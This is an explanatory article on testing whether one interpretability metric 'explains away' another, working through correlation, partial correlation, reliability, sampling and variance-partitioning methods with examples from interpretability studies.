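# When one interpretability metric explains away another: how to test the claim

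## What "explained away" can mean for two correlated metrics

Interpretability research studies how AI models turn inputs into outputs, often by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers summarize their findings in metrics, which score some property of a model, one of its components, or its response to a prompt. Two metrics with quite different origins often rise and fall together. When the correlation is very high, researchers may conclude that one metric "explains away" the other, meaning roughly that the second adds nothing to the first. The phrase can stand for at least four claims that need different evidence, so a team can have good grounds for one and none for another.

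"Explaining away" also has a separate technical sense in causal reasoning. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes how two causes compete as explanations once someone has observed their common effect. In an example from Pearl and Russell's *Bayesian Networks*, seeing a wet pavement makes rain more likely, and then learning that a sprinkler is on makes rain less likely again.

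### Metrics and constructs

A probe score is a common interpretability metric. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from another model's activations. Given a prompt, it might output a probability that the request is harmful.

Other metrics describe a single component, such as an attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens (words or fragments of words) to later ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two ways of scoring heads across 12 models. The induction score is measured on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. It records how strongly a head attends, from each repeated token, to the token that followed its first occurrence. The function-vector score is measured on prompts that contain worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled. It records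 how much the probability of the correct answer recovers when the head is given its average activation from intact prompts. Researchers have proposed both induction heads and function-vector heads as the basis of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

Measuring a behavioural rate requires no access to a model's internals. The refusal rate, for instance, is the share of requests in a set that a model declines.

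Below, A is a metric that supposedly explains away another metric, B, and Y is the outcome that researchers use both to predict. For example, A and B could be two probe scores that predict whether a model will refuse a prompt, and Y would be whether it refuses.

A metric is also distinct from its construct, the property it is meant to measure. A harm probe outputs a number, while its construct is whatever the model represents about harm, if anything. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) describes a common error in the social sciences, in which researchers control for a metric and then write as though they had controlled for its construct. For example, they might control for a single survey question about income bracket and treat that as controlling for income. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with a probe,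 because they tend to name it after its construct.

### What a correlation of 0.94 means

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variance in one set that is accounted for by a straight-line prediction from the other. At r = 0.94 the square is 0.8836, so A and B share 88.4% of their variance, leaving 11.6% unshared.

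That remainder is larger than it sounds. The square root of 0.1164 is 0.34, so predictions of B from A will typically miss by about a third of B's standard deviation. The remainder could also contain a real signal, since an outcome uncorrelated with A could still correlate with B at up to 0.34.

A correlation coefficient depends on which items it is calculated from. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two instruments for measuring how fast a person can breathe out. Their readings correlated at 0.94 across all 17 people, but at 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. The correlations were lower within each group because the true values were less spread out, which lowers r even when the measurement errors stay the same size.

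Correlations between AI metrics also depend on which items are compared, sometimes in less predictable directions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a new metric for explanation methods with five established ones. Across all combinations of dataset, model, method and data split pooled together, the new metric's correlation with one of them, infidelity, was only 0.12. Within a single dataset, model and split, which is the setting where someone has to choose a method, it was 0.43. For another established metric, faithfulness correlation, the value instead fell from 0.63 to 0.45. To interpret a result such as "r = 0.94", readers therefore need to know whether the items were prompts, heads, layers or whole models, and how widely they ranged.

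Two more statistics bring in the outcome. A regression predicts Y from a weighted sum of other variables, and a regression weight is the change in predicted Y for a one-unit rise in one variable while the others stay the same. Researchers often standardise every variable first, so that its standard deviation is 1 and the weights are comparable. With a single predictor, as *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* explains, the standardised weight is simply the correlation, and its square is R², the share of variance in Y that the regression explains. With two predictors, each weight depends on the other predictor as well:

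weight of B = (r_BY − r_AB × r_AY) / (1 − r_AB²)

The partial correlation of B and Y, controlling for A, is the correlation left between them after a regression has taken A out of both. The procedure has three steps:

1. Regress B on A and keep the residuals, the part of each B score that A does not predict.
2. Regress Y on A and keep those residuals as well.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

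*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure to check whether metrics of separation in a model's activations still track steerability after accounting for differences between layers or between datasets. Steerability is how readily researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations. The result of such a check is usually a matter of degree. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), controlling for two easily computed quantities, a model's confidence in its output and the size of its activations, removed an average of 60.3% of a probe's raw correlation across 14 models (range 43.8% to 75.8%), so the probe's signal only partly duplicated those quantities.

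For two metrics, the three steps come down to a formula with the same numerator as the regression weight:

partial correlation of B and Y = (r_BY − r_AB × r_AY) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_AY²))

Suppose that A correlates with B at 0.94 and with Y at 0.60. If B correlates with Y at 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.564, the numerator is zero, and so are B's weight and partial correlation. If B correlates with Y at 0.60 instead, its weight is 0.31 and its partial correlation is 0.13. The correlation between A and B is not enough to determine which case holds, because B's correlation with Y could be anywhere between 0.29 and 0.84.

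Reliability is the share of a metric's variance that is not measurement error. It can be low for language models. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment by other researchers in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. Reliability also depends on what varies between measurements. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines autointerpretability scores, which rate how well a written description of a model's feature predicts when that feature is active. For one such score on the model Apertus-8B, the intraclass correlation (a measure of consistency across repeated measurements, where 1 is perfect) was 0.93 across paraphrases and 0.16 across text corpora.

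Error in either metric limits how strongly the two can correlate. As Lin notes, an observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of a metric's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 allows a correlation of at most 0.63. In the running example, if A and B correlate at 0.94 and their errors are independent, each must have a reliability of at least 0.884. Two of the 32 intraclass correlations in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* are that high. A correlation of 0.94 between two less reliable scores would be a reason to suspect that they share errors, for instance because both come from the same noisy sample of text.

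### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who writes that A explains away B may be making any of these claims:

1. The prediction claim: B adds nothing to a prediction of Y that already uses A.
2. The replacement claim: A can take B's place in practice.
3. The construct claim: A and B measure one construct.
4. The mechanism claim: B's link with Y arises from the mechanism that A measures.

The prediction claim is that, for one outcome Y and one population of items, adding B's scores to A's does not improve predictions of Y on new items. If the relations are linear, this means that r_BY equals 0.94 times r_AY. The claim can be tested by comparing predictions with and without B on items not used to fit the regressions, or by measuring the rise in R² that variance partitioning assigns to B. Either way, the uncertainty has to be small enough to exclude any gain that would matter. A non-significant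 weight for B is not enough, because a small sample can produce one even when B adds information. Support for the claim on one outcome also doesn't establish it for another. B may add nothing to A when predicting refusals and still help predict factual errors, because those may depend on the 11.6% of B's variance that A does not explain.

The replacement claim is that users who switch from metric B to metric A would keep making the same choices, or close enough for their purpose. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* states the simplest version: a metric that only reproduces an existing metric's ranking is a reformulation of it, and people who already compute the old metric gain nothing from the new one. Users can test the claim by counting the choices that change, on the kind of items they will meet, and comparing that count with a tolerance they fixed beforehand.

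Two metrics can correlate at 0.94 and still fail that test badly. The two breathing instruments in Bland and Altman's comparison could differ by nearly 80 litres per minute in either direction, on readings that ran from under 200 to over 650. The two statisticians judged this unacceptable for clinical use. Interpretability metrics seldom share a unit, so researchers would first have to convert A's scores to B's scale, but the scatter left after conversion would cause the same problem. The problem is most noticeable when researchers use a metric to pick out extreme cases. If A and B are normally distributed and correlate at 0.94, about a quarter of the items in the top tenth on A fall outside the top tenth on B. With a cut-off at the top 2%, which Yin and Steinhardt use to identify induction heads and function-vector heads, about a third fall outside.

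The construct claim is that A and B measure the same property of the model. On one causal account of measurement, which Lin takes up from earlier psychometric work, a metric measures a property only if the model has that property and changes in it produce changes in the score. A single property must therefore drive both scores, and whatever the metrics do not share must be error or a side effect of how each one works. Testing the claim includes estimating each metric's reliability, correcting the correlation for unreliability, and looking for conditions under which two separate constructs should diverge. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because distinct properties can be closely correlated, as people's height and arm span are.

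Prediction is also a poor test of the construct claim. Psychologists often argue that two metrics must measure different things because each predicts Y after controlling for the other, but Westfall and Yarkoni point out that two noisy measures of the same thing produce that pattern too. The numbers above can arise this way. If A and B measure the same property, each with a reliability of 0.94 and independent errors, they will correlate at 0.94. If each also correlates with Y at 0.60, B keeps its weight of 0.31 alongside A, because two noisy measurements estimate the property better than one. The construct claim is then true even though the prediction claim is false.

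The mechanism claim is the most ambitious of the four and the one that matters to many interpretability researchers. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish several uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical use, a mechanism is a causal function that transforms some variables inside the model into others, and so accounts for part of the path from input to output. The mechanism claim is true if the process that A measures produces Y, and B predicts Y only because B correlates with that process. Interrupting the process should then change Y, while changing what B measures without affecting the process should not.

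Observations of a model cannot establish the mechanism claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier part of the model could be driving both. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions of the test, but still hasn't shown that it found "the" refusal mechanism. A correlation between A and B, however high, is on the lowest rung, as are all regressions and partial correlations built on it. The mechanism claim needs interventions that change what one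 metric measures without changing what the other measures.

### Why the other claims do not establish a mechanism

Each of the first three claims can be true while the mechanism claim is false, and small examples are enough to show it.

The prediction claim can be true even when metric A measures a component that has no effect on the behavior. Suppose one component computes a signal that makes a model refuse, and a second copies the signal exactly but sends the copy nowhere. Metric A scores the copy. Metric B scores the original with a little random noise, so B correlates with the signal, and therefore with A, at 0.94. If A correlates with refusal at 0.60, B correlates with it at 0.564, and B's partial correlation with refusal, controlling for A, is zero. A therefore explains B away in a regression, but disabling the copying component would not prevent any refusals, because only the other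 component, which B measures, contributes to them.

The replacement claim can hold because of a coincidence in the data. Suppose every harmful request in a team's test set is long and every harmless one is short. A probe that responds only to length (A) will flag the same prompts as a probe that responds to harmful content (B), and the team could use A in place of B as long as its prompts keep that pattern. But if the model refuses because of content, padding a harmless request with extra words will raise A without changing the refusal rate.

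People most easily confuse the construct claim with a claim about mechanism, because it already concerns something real behind the scores. Two thermometers used on the same patients will agree closely because they measure one construct, body temperature, and both may predict how long a patient stays ill. But if an infection causes both the fever and the long illness, the fever does not prolong the illness, and cooling the patients will not cure them any sooner. In the same way, two probes can both measure a property that a model represents but does not use.

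How often metrics fail to track mechanisms is an empirical question, and some results are discouraging. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examines metrics of chain-of-thought faithfulness, meaning how well a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer. Across five models and three sets of questions, three correlational metrics had average rank correlations between 0.00 and 0.22 with an intervention-based metric. Nobody could have inferred the causal results from the correlational ones, though this is only one family of metrics and others may do better.

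In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short copied sequences into the training text of language models with up to a billion parameters. This reliably raised the activity of induction heads but did not consistently improve the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. On one group of tasks, the largest model did best without the extra sequences. A high induction score therefore shows that a head can perform a certain kind of copying, but not how much the model's performance depends on it.

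Interventions can also support a mechanism claim. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in most of their models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction scores, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector scores. Earlier studies had credited induction heads with in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads of each kind while sparing those that ranked high on the other score, they found that accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. These interventions make it defensible to say something like "the function-vector score explains away the induction score" for accuracy in these models. The correlation between the two scores helped mislead the earlier studies, although Yin and Steinhardt attribute more of the disagreement to the different metric of in-context learning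 that some of those studies used.

### Correlation has no direction

Correlation is symmetric, but explanation has a direction. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, even though anyone who knows the sun's angle can calculate either length from the other. Pearl and Russell illustrate this with two diagrams, one with an arrow from fire to smoke and the other with an arrow from smoke to fire. Both can represent any pattern of joint occurrence equally well, but only the first gives the right answer about what would happen if someone intervened. Accuracy alone doesn't supply the direction either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, a bird guidebook can describe a species perfectly without explaining anything about how it came to look or behave that way.

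So a paper that concludes from r = 0.94 that A explains away B would have exactly as much support for concluding that B explains away A. In practice, the choice usually depends on which metric is older, takes less compute or is easier to understand. Those can be good reasons to prefer a metric, but they don't show which one accounts for the other.

The metrics' correlations with Y do distinguish them, but the distinction is fragile. If A correlates with Y at 0.60 and B at 0.564, B's partial correlation with Y is zero controlling for A, while A's is 0.25 controlling for B. If the two figures are swapped, B explains A away. If both correlations are 0.60, each metric's weight falls from 0.60 to 0.31 when the other enters the regression, so each explains away about half of the other. The verdict therefore depends on a gap of 0.036 between two correlations, and the standard error of that gap is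 about 0.03 in a sample of 100 items with normally distributed scores.

Even a gap that holds up in a large sample may only reflect a difference in measurement noise. Random error lowers a metric's correlation with every other variable, including Y, so when two metrics track the same signal, the less noisy one will seem to explain away the other. In the example above, A seemed to explain away B because A was less noisy, even though A scored the inert copy and B scored the component that made the model refuse.

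## Finding out why the two metrics correlate

A regression cannot show why metrics A and B correlate. Some possible reasons have little to do with the property either metric is named after. The two may correlate because their formulas are nearly the same, because the sample mixes very different models, or because ten observations lined up by chance. A team can check for all three before fitting anything, mostly by using the metrics' definitions and the scores it already has.

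### Shared ingredients

It helps to write both formulas out and mark every term, dataset and processing step that they have in common. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, compare metrics whose definitions are short enough to do this in full. They wanted to know whether the explanations that language models give for their answers are faithful, meaning that they mention what actually influenced the answer. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and recorded three quantities:

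- M is 1 if the model's explanation mentions the inserted word, and 0 otherwise.
- I_D is 1 if the insertion changed the model's top answer, and 0 otherwise.
- I_C is the distance that the insertion moved the model's probabilities for the possible answers, from 0 (no change) to 1.

Three metrics combine these quantities:

CT = average of M over insertions with I_D = 1

CCT = correlation of M with I_C

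phi-CCT = correlation of M with I_D

The Counterfactual Test (CT) is the oldest of the three metrics. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) introduced the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which needs the model's answer probabilities, and companies do not always release those. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed phi-CCT, which needs only the text of the answers. They computed all three metrics for 62 models on three datasets under various prompts, treating each combination of model, dataset and prompt as one observation. Phi-CCT predicted CCT with an R² of 0.92, a correlation of about 0.96. For CT, the R² was 0.06.

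Phi-CCT and CCT are nearly the same metric. Both correlate M with the effect of the insertion, but I_D records whether the model's answer changed, while I_C records how much it changed. Errors in M also affect both scores. Because M is computed by matching strings, it misses synonyms and counts the inserted word as mentioned even when the explanation calls it irrelevant.

Shared terms do not guarantee a high correlation, though. CT uses the same M and I_D as phi-CCT, but it leaves out the insertions that changed nothing, so a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in its explanation. A little algebra shows how much this matters. If F is the share of harmless insertions that the explanations mention, p the share of insertions that change the answer, and m the share that the explanations mention overall, then

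phi-CCT = (CT − F) × √(p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m)))

Suppose one insertion in ten changes the answer and two models both have a CT of 0.8. The model that mentions 10% of the insertions that don't change the answer has a phi-CCT of 0.56, while the one that mentions 70% of them has a phi-CCT of 0.07.

Phi-CCT and CCT can differ when small shifts in probability change the top answer and large ones don't. Suppose there are two possible answers. An insertion that moves one of them from 49% to 51% changes the top answer, so I_D is 1, but I_C is only 0.02. An insertion that moves it from 1% to 49% leaves the top answer the same, so I_D is 0, but I_C is 0.48. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind of insertion, a model that mentioned only the words that caused the larger shift would have a CCT of 1 and a phi-CCT of −1.

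Siegel and colleagues found few such cases in their data, where most insertions barely moved the probabilities. They also considered whether instruction tuning was responsible, since training models to follow requests tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1. Phi-CCT still explained most of the variance in CCT among models without that training. This is good support for their replacement claim, at least for questions like theirs. Borderline questions would need a new comparison. But the correlation of 0.96 is mostly a consequence of how they built phi-CCT, so it gives no independent evidence that either metric measures faithfulness.

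Two metrics sometimes correlate because they share a processing step that appears in neither formula. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored seven language models on four question sets. Their correctness score is the share of answers that match the reference answer, and their consistency score is how often three responses to the same question agree. Across the 28 combinations of model and question set, the two scores correlated at 0.928. Both scores rely on the same program to extract a final answer from each response, and Şenol and colleagues attribute the correlation to this shared step.

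An earlier version of their consistency score compared whole responses, so a model that wrote "The answer is 30." and then "5 × 6 = 30" counted as inconsistent. The correlations among their answer-based scores rose substantially after they switched to extracted answers, but they also corrected errors in the correctness score at the same time. By contrast, their local coherence score, which is based on contradictions between successive sentences of the reasoning and does not use extracted answers, had a correlation of −0.08 with correctness.

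The extraction program probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. One of the three responses used to compute the consistency score is also the one graded for correctness. Two correct answers to the same question also always agree, so an accurate model has to be fairly consistent whatever program extracts its answers.

If A and B are averages over many prompts, a team can test for shared sampling error by computing A on one half of the prompts and B on the other. If the correlation is well below the correlation when both are computed on the same half, shared sampling error caused part of the same-half correlation. Splitting the prompts doesn't remove correlation caused by a shared formula or extraction step, so the team needs a second implementation or a control to test for that.

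Tieman and Markou (2026) give an example of a control in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their responses together, but the result also depends on the responses' length and on how often each character occurs. To control for these, they shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, which preserves both properties but destroys order, and regressed the original distances on the shuffled ones. Larger original distances were weakly associated with more shared wrong answers between models, whereas larger residuals from the regression were associated with fewer. The residuals also correlated more strongly than the original distances with a measure of difference in meaning (0.79 compared with 0.66), so a control does not necessarily lower a correlation.

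A low correlation is also ambiguous. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* notes that its new metric could differ from established ones because it tests something else or only because it scores on another scale. To separate these two explanations, psychologists use the multitrait-multimethod design, which measures each of several properties with several methods.

### Across models or within one model

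Two metrics can correlate across models without correlating across the prompts, languages or components of any single model. As an extreme example, suppose differences between models make up 94% of the variance in both A and B, the models' averages on the two metrics correlate perfectly, and the remaining 6% of the variance in A is unrelated to the remaining 6% in B. The correlation over all the data is then 0.94, but the correlation within every model is zero.

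Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report real correlations at both levels. They studied cross-lingual sharing, the extent to which a model represents different languages in the same way, in 21 models. As an outcome they used transfer: they trained each model further on English examples of a task and tested it in other languages. Three of their metrics can be calculated for single languages as well as for whole models:

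- Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO) counts how often a token's nearest neighbours among the model's activations come from other languages.
- Average Neuron-wise Correlation (ANC) measures how similarly each neuron responds to a sentence and its translation.
- Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of similarities among sentences in two languages.

For the comparison within models they used nine languages, which gives 189 points. The table shows rank correlations with transfer.

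| Metric | Across 21 models | Median within a model | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.68 | 20 of 21 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 20 of 21 |
| CKA, all language pairs | 0.14 | 0.32 | 17 of 21 |

ILO has the highest correlation with transfer across models, but ANC has the highest median correlation within them. CKA looks useless across models but is somewhat related to transfer within most of them, and its median correlation rises to 0.47 when it compares each language only with English. Each within-model correlation rests on nine languages, so the individual values are noisy. When Holmström and colleagues pooled all 189 points and controlled for each model's overall transfer, the correlation was 0.73 for ILO and 0.69 for ANC measured against English.

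Which level matters depends on the claim. Choosing between models requires the correlation across models. Predicting which languages a particular model will handle well requires the correlation within models, where ILO's advantage mostly disappears. A team that wants to replace one probe with another to monitor a single deployed model should compare the probes across that model's prompts, because a correlation across 20 models is nearly irrelevant to that decision.

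Researchers can also design a study to make its comparisons within a single model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into separate features, are better for steering when their features are easier to interpret. In each of three models, it compares 30 autoencoders attached to the same layer, so differences between models cannot produce the correlation.

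### The number of independent observations

Correlations from small samples are imprecise, and the imprecision is lopsided because r cannot exceed 1. The usual remedy is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 so that the sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.94, z is 1.738. With 10 models the standard error is 1/√7 = 0.378, so the 95% interval for z is 1.738 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or 0.997 to 2.479. Converting both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) gives 0.76 to 0.99. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

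| Independent observations | 95% interval for r = 0.94 | Unshared variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 to nearly 1 | 1% to 89% |
| 10 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 3% to 42% |
| 20 | 0.85 to 0.98 | 5% to 27% |
| 100 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 8% to 17% |

The last column matters most for a claim that A explains away B. With 10 models, a correlation of 0.94 is still consistent with two fifths of B's variance being unrelated to A.

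Small samples can also hide a real relationship. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.60 (p = 0.209) between one interpretability score and image-classification accuracy across six vision models. Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.95 to 0.41, though it is only a rough approximation for rank correlations and for so few models. The result is compatible with a strong negative relationship or with none, so "does not predict" is too strong a conclusion.

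These intervals assume that the observations are independent, but models from the same family are not. They usually share an architecture, training data and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so whatever raises one model's scores tends to raise the others' too. If five models in a family had identical scores, they would add five points to the plot but only as much information as one. Real families fall between that case and full independence. Holmström and colleagues studied 21 models from five families and put the effective sample size for comparisons between families at "closer to five", which is the first row of the table.

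They therefore ran a test that compares models only with others in the same family. They shuffled the transfer scores within each family 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a correlation at least as high as the real one. ILO passed this test (p = 0.014), but ANC did not (p = 0.40) despite its correlation of 0.84, so that correlation comes largely from differences between families. In the XGLM family, models with higher ANC scores tended to transfer worse (a correlation of −0.70), although with five models that could easily be chance.

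Other kinds of data have the same problem. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models in 703 pairs, so each model appears in 37 of them. Treating the pairs as independent would produce an interval of 0.93 to 0.95 around a correlation of 0.94, which is far too narrow, so they resampled models instead. Siegel and colleagues made many insertions into each question, so they resampled questions. The general rule is to resample whatever was drawn independently, but with only a handful of families, even that gives a rough answer.

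### The range of models sampled

As with the two breathing instruments, r depends on how widely the sample ranges. Suppose B rises with A along a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere. The ratio r² / (1 − r²) is then proportional to the variance of A. Doubling the standard deviation of A quadruples the ratio, which raises a correlation of 0.81 to 0.94. Quadrupling the standard deviation raises a correlation of 0.57 to 0.94. So a team that tests models of one size may find 0.57 and conclude that A and B are quite different, while another that tests models of all sizes finds 0.94 and concludes that they are the same.

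A wide range of model sizes can also create a correlation between otherwise unrelated metrics. If A and B each correlate with the logarithm of model size at 0.97 and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94. Among models of a single size, the correlation would be zero. Differences in general capability can make safety scores correlate in the same way.

The partial correlation controlling for model size distinguishes these possibilities. Holmström and colleagues' models range from 125 million to 14 billion parameters, so size was an obvious possible explanation. Controlling for it lowered ILO's correlation with transfer only from 0.90 to 0.84 and left ANC's at 0.84.

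The range of training data can also affect a correlation. OPT, one of the five model families, learned almost entirely from English text, and its models scored low on sharing and on transfer. Without OPT, ILO's correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.78 and ANC's fell to 0.64, while a fourth metric's rose from 0.52 to 0.66. Part of ILO's original correlation therefore reflects the difference between multilingual and English-only models, which is easy to identify without an interpretability metric. It is worth recalculating any high correlation without its most extreme group and reporting both figures.

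### The checks applied to a correlation of 0.928

Şenol and colleagues found a correlation close to 0.94 between correctness and consistency, and they publish enough scores for anyone to run the remaining checks. A reader might well conclude from this correlation that correctness explains away consistency, so there is no need to ask a model the same question three times.

The 28 observations mix seven models with four question sets. Taking each set separately gives these correlations across the seven models:

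| Question set | Form of answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A number | 0.995 |
| MMLU | One of four options | 0.92 |
| Synthetic questions | Mixed | 0.87 |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 0.77 |

The correlation seems to be lower on the synthetic set because the models' correctness varies less there. It runs from 0.64 to 0.80 on the synthetic questions and from 0.24 to 0.90 on GSM8K, where its standard deviation is about 5.5 times as large. Putting that difference into the ratio above gives a predicted drop in correlation from 0.995 to about 0.87, which matches the observed value, though with only seven models a match this close is partly luck.

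Range does not explain the StrategyQA result, where the same calculation predicts 0.97. The form of the answers is a better explanation. If a model has probability q of answering a question correctly, two of its responses are both right with probability q². When the answer is a number, wrong responses seldom match, so consistency is close to q² and closely tracks correctness. When the answer is yes or no, two wrong responses always match, which adds (1 − q)² to consistency. A model with q = 0.2 would agree with itself 4% of the time on numerical questions but 68% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where its correctness score would therefore be a poor guide to its consistency.

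The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each model appears four times. Şenol and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97 but caution that the observations are not fully independent. If only the seven models were independent, Fisher's formula would give 0.58 to 0.99. The correlation of 0.928 is also the highest of the 15 they calculated, so it is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

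The two smallest models also widen the range. Averaged over all the questions, correctness and consistency correlate at 0.98 across the seven models and at 0.94 without those two. Leaving them out therefore raises the unshared variance from 4% to 11%.

So correctness can nearly replace consistency for numerical questions, largely for arithmetic reasons, but not for yes-or-no questions. Before putting the two scores into a regression, a team would do better to collect new responses for the consistency score, extract their answers with a separately written program, and analyse each type of answer on its own.

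## Dividing the explained variance between the two metrics

Once a team has ruled out shared ingredients and mixed samples, it can put A and B into one regression and divide the variance they explain in Y. Suppose A and B are two probe scores, and Y is how often a model refuses each of 100 prompts over repeated runs. A and B correlate at 0.94, A correlates with Y at 0.60, and B with Y at 0.55.

### The formulas for two metrics

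With every variable standardised, the calculation needs only those three correlations. The earlier formula for B's weight also gives A's weight once A and B change places, and Guilford Press' *Regression Primer* gives the rest:

R² = weight of A × r_AY + weight of B × r_BY

unique variance of A = R² − r_BY²

unique variance of B = R² − r_AY²

common variance = r_AY² + r_BY² − R²

The two unique parts and the common part add up to R². (The common part can come out negative, which is a sign of suppression.) In the example, 1 − r_AB² is 0.1164, and the results are:

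| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | (0.60 − 0.94 × 0.55) / 0.1164 | 0.71 |
| Weight of B | (0.55 − 0.94 × 0.60) / 0.1164 | −0.12 |
| R² | 0.713 × 0.60 − 0.120 × 0.55 | 0.362 |
| Unique variance of A | 0.3617 − 0.55² | 0.059 |
| Unique variance of B | 0.3617 − 0.60² | 0.002 |
| Common variance | 0.60² + 0.55² − 0.3617 | 0.301 |

A alone explains 36.0% of the variance in Y, and adding B raises that by 0.17 percentage points. In a sample of this size, adding a column of random numbers would raise it by about 0.65 points on average, because regression also fits chance patterns. Adjusted R², which corrects for this, falls from 0.353 to 0.349 when B is added. On these figures, B looks useless for predicting Y once A is available.

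B is still related to Y. It explains 30% of the variance by itself, and its scores correlate at 0.91 with the regression's predictions, even though its weight in that regression is close to zero. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* treats this combination as a sign of collinearity and warns that researchers who look only at the weights may dismiss such a predictor. Most of the variance the regression explains (83%) is common variance, which either metric could account for alone.

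### How the order of entry decides the verdict

In hierarchical regression, researchers enter predictors in an order fixed in advance and record how much R² rises at each step. Suppose two teams do this with the same 100 prompts. The team that enters A first reports that A explains 36.0% of the variance and B adds 0.2%. The team that enters B first reports that B explains 30.3% and A adds 5.9%.

Both teams end with the same regression, but each credits the common variance to the metric it entered first. The team that started with B could claim to have explained away most of A, because 84% of the variance that A explains is common variance. The team that started with A could make the same claim about B, for which the figure is 99%. The teams will agree if they compare only the variance added by the second metric in each order, which is that metric's unique variance.

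Hierarchical regression works well when something outside the data determines which metric to enter first. For example, if a team already computes A for every prompt and is deciding whether to add B, it needs to know how much more variance B explains after A. Otherwise, the order is arbitrary. *Comparing Facets of Emotion Dysregulation as Daily Cannabis Use Predictors* gives this as a reason to use dominance analysis instead.

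Letting software choose the order is worse. In stepwise regression, the program enters the predictor with the smallest p-value, which here is A, and stops when no remaining predictor is significant. The output would contain only A, which could be mistaken for a finding, but even if the true correlations were 0.60 and 0.55, B would have the higher correlation in about 4% of samples of 100 prompts. Guilford Press advises against stepwise methods, mainly because they capitalise on chance.

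### Splitting the common variance

Commonality analysis, which dates from the 1960s, avoids the problem of order by reporting the common variance separately. Two metrics give three parts to report, but the number grows quickly. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, count 7 for three predictors and 31 for five. The common parts can also be large even when the correlations are much lower than 0.94. In simulations with three features, *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that with even moderate correlations, about half of the explained variance could not be clearly attributed to any one feature.

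Many researchers want a single figure for each metric instead. Dominance analysis provides one by averaging a metric's contribution over every possible order of entry. For two metrics, this amounts to giving each its unique variance plus half of the common variance:

share of A = 0.059 + 0.301 / 2 = 0.210

share of B = 0.002 + 0.301 / 2 = 0.152

Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace the idea to a 1980 textbook and show that several fields have since reinvented it. Dominance analysis, hierarchical partitioning and averaging over orderings all produce the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Chang and Chen (2025) note in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* that a faster method, relative weights, gives the same shares when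 there are only two predictors.

The shares are attractive to report because they add up to R² and are never negative, but they are much less useful for deciding whether A explains B away. With two metrics, the gap between the shares always equals r_AY² − r_BY², so dominance analysis ranks A and B by the size of their simple correlations with Y. It can also give B a substantial share when B adds nothing. If B's correlation with Y were 0.564, its weight and unique variance would both be zero, but its share would be 0.159 out of 0.360, or 44%. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) reports the same behaviour in engineering models, where an input with no role in the model can receive part of the output's variance.

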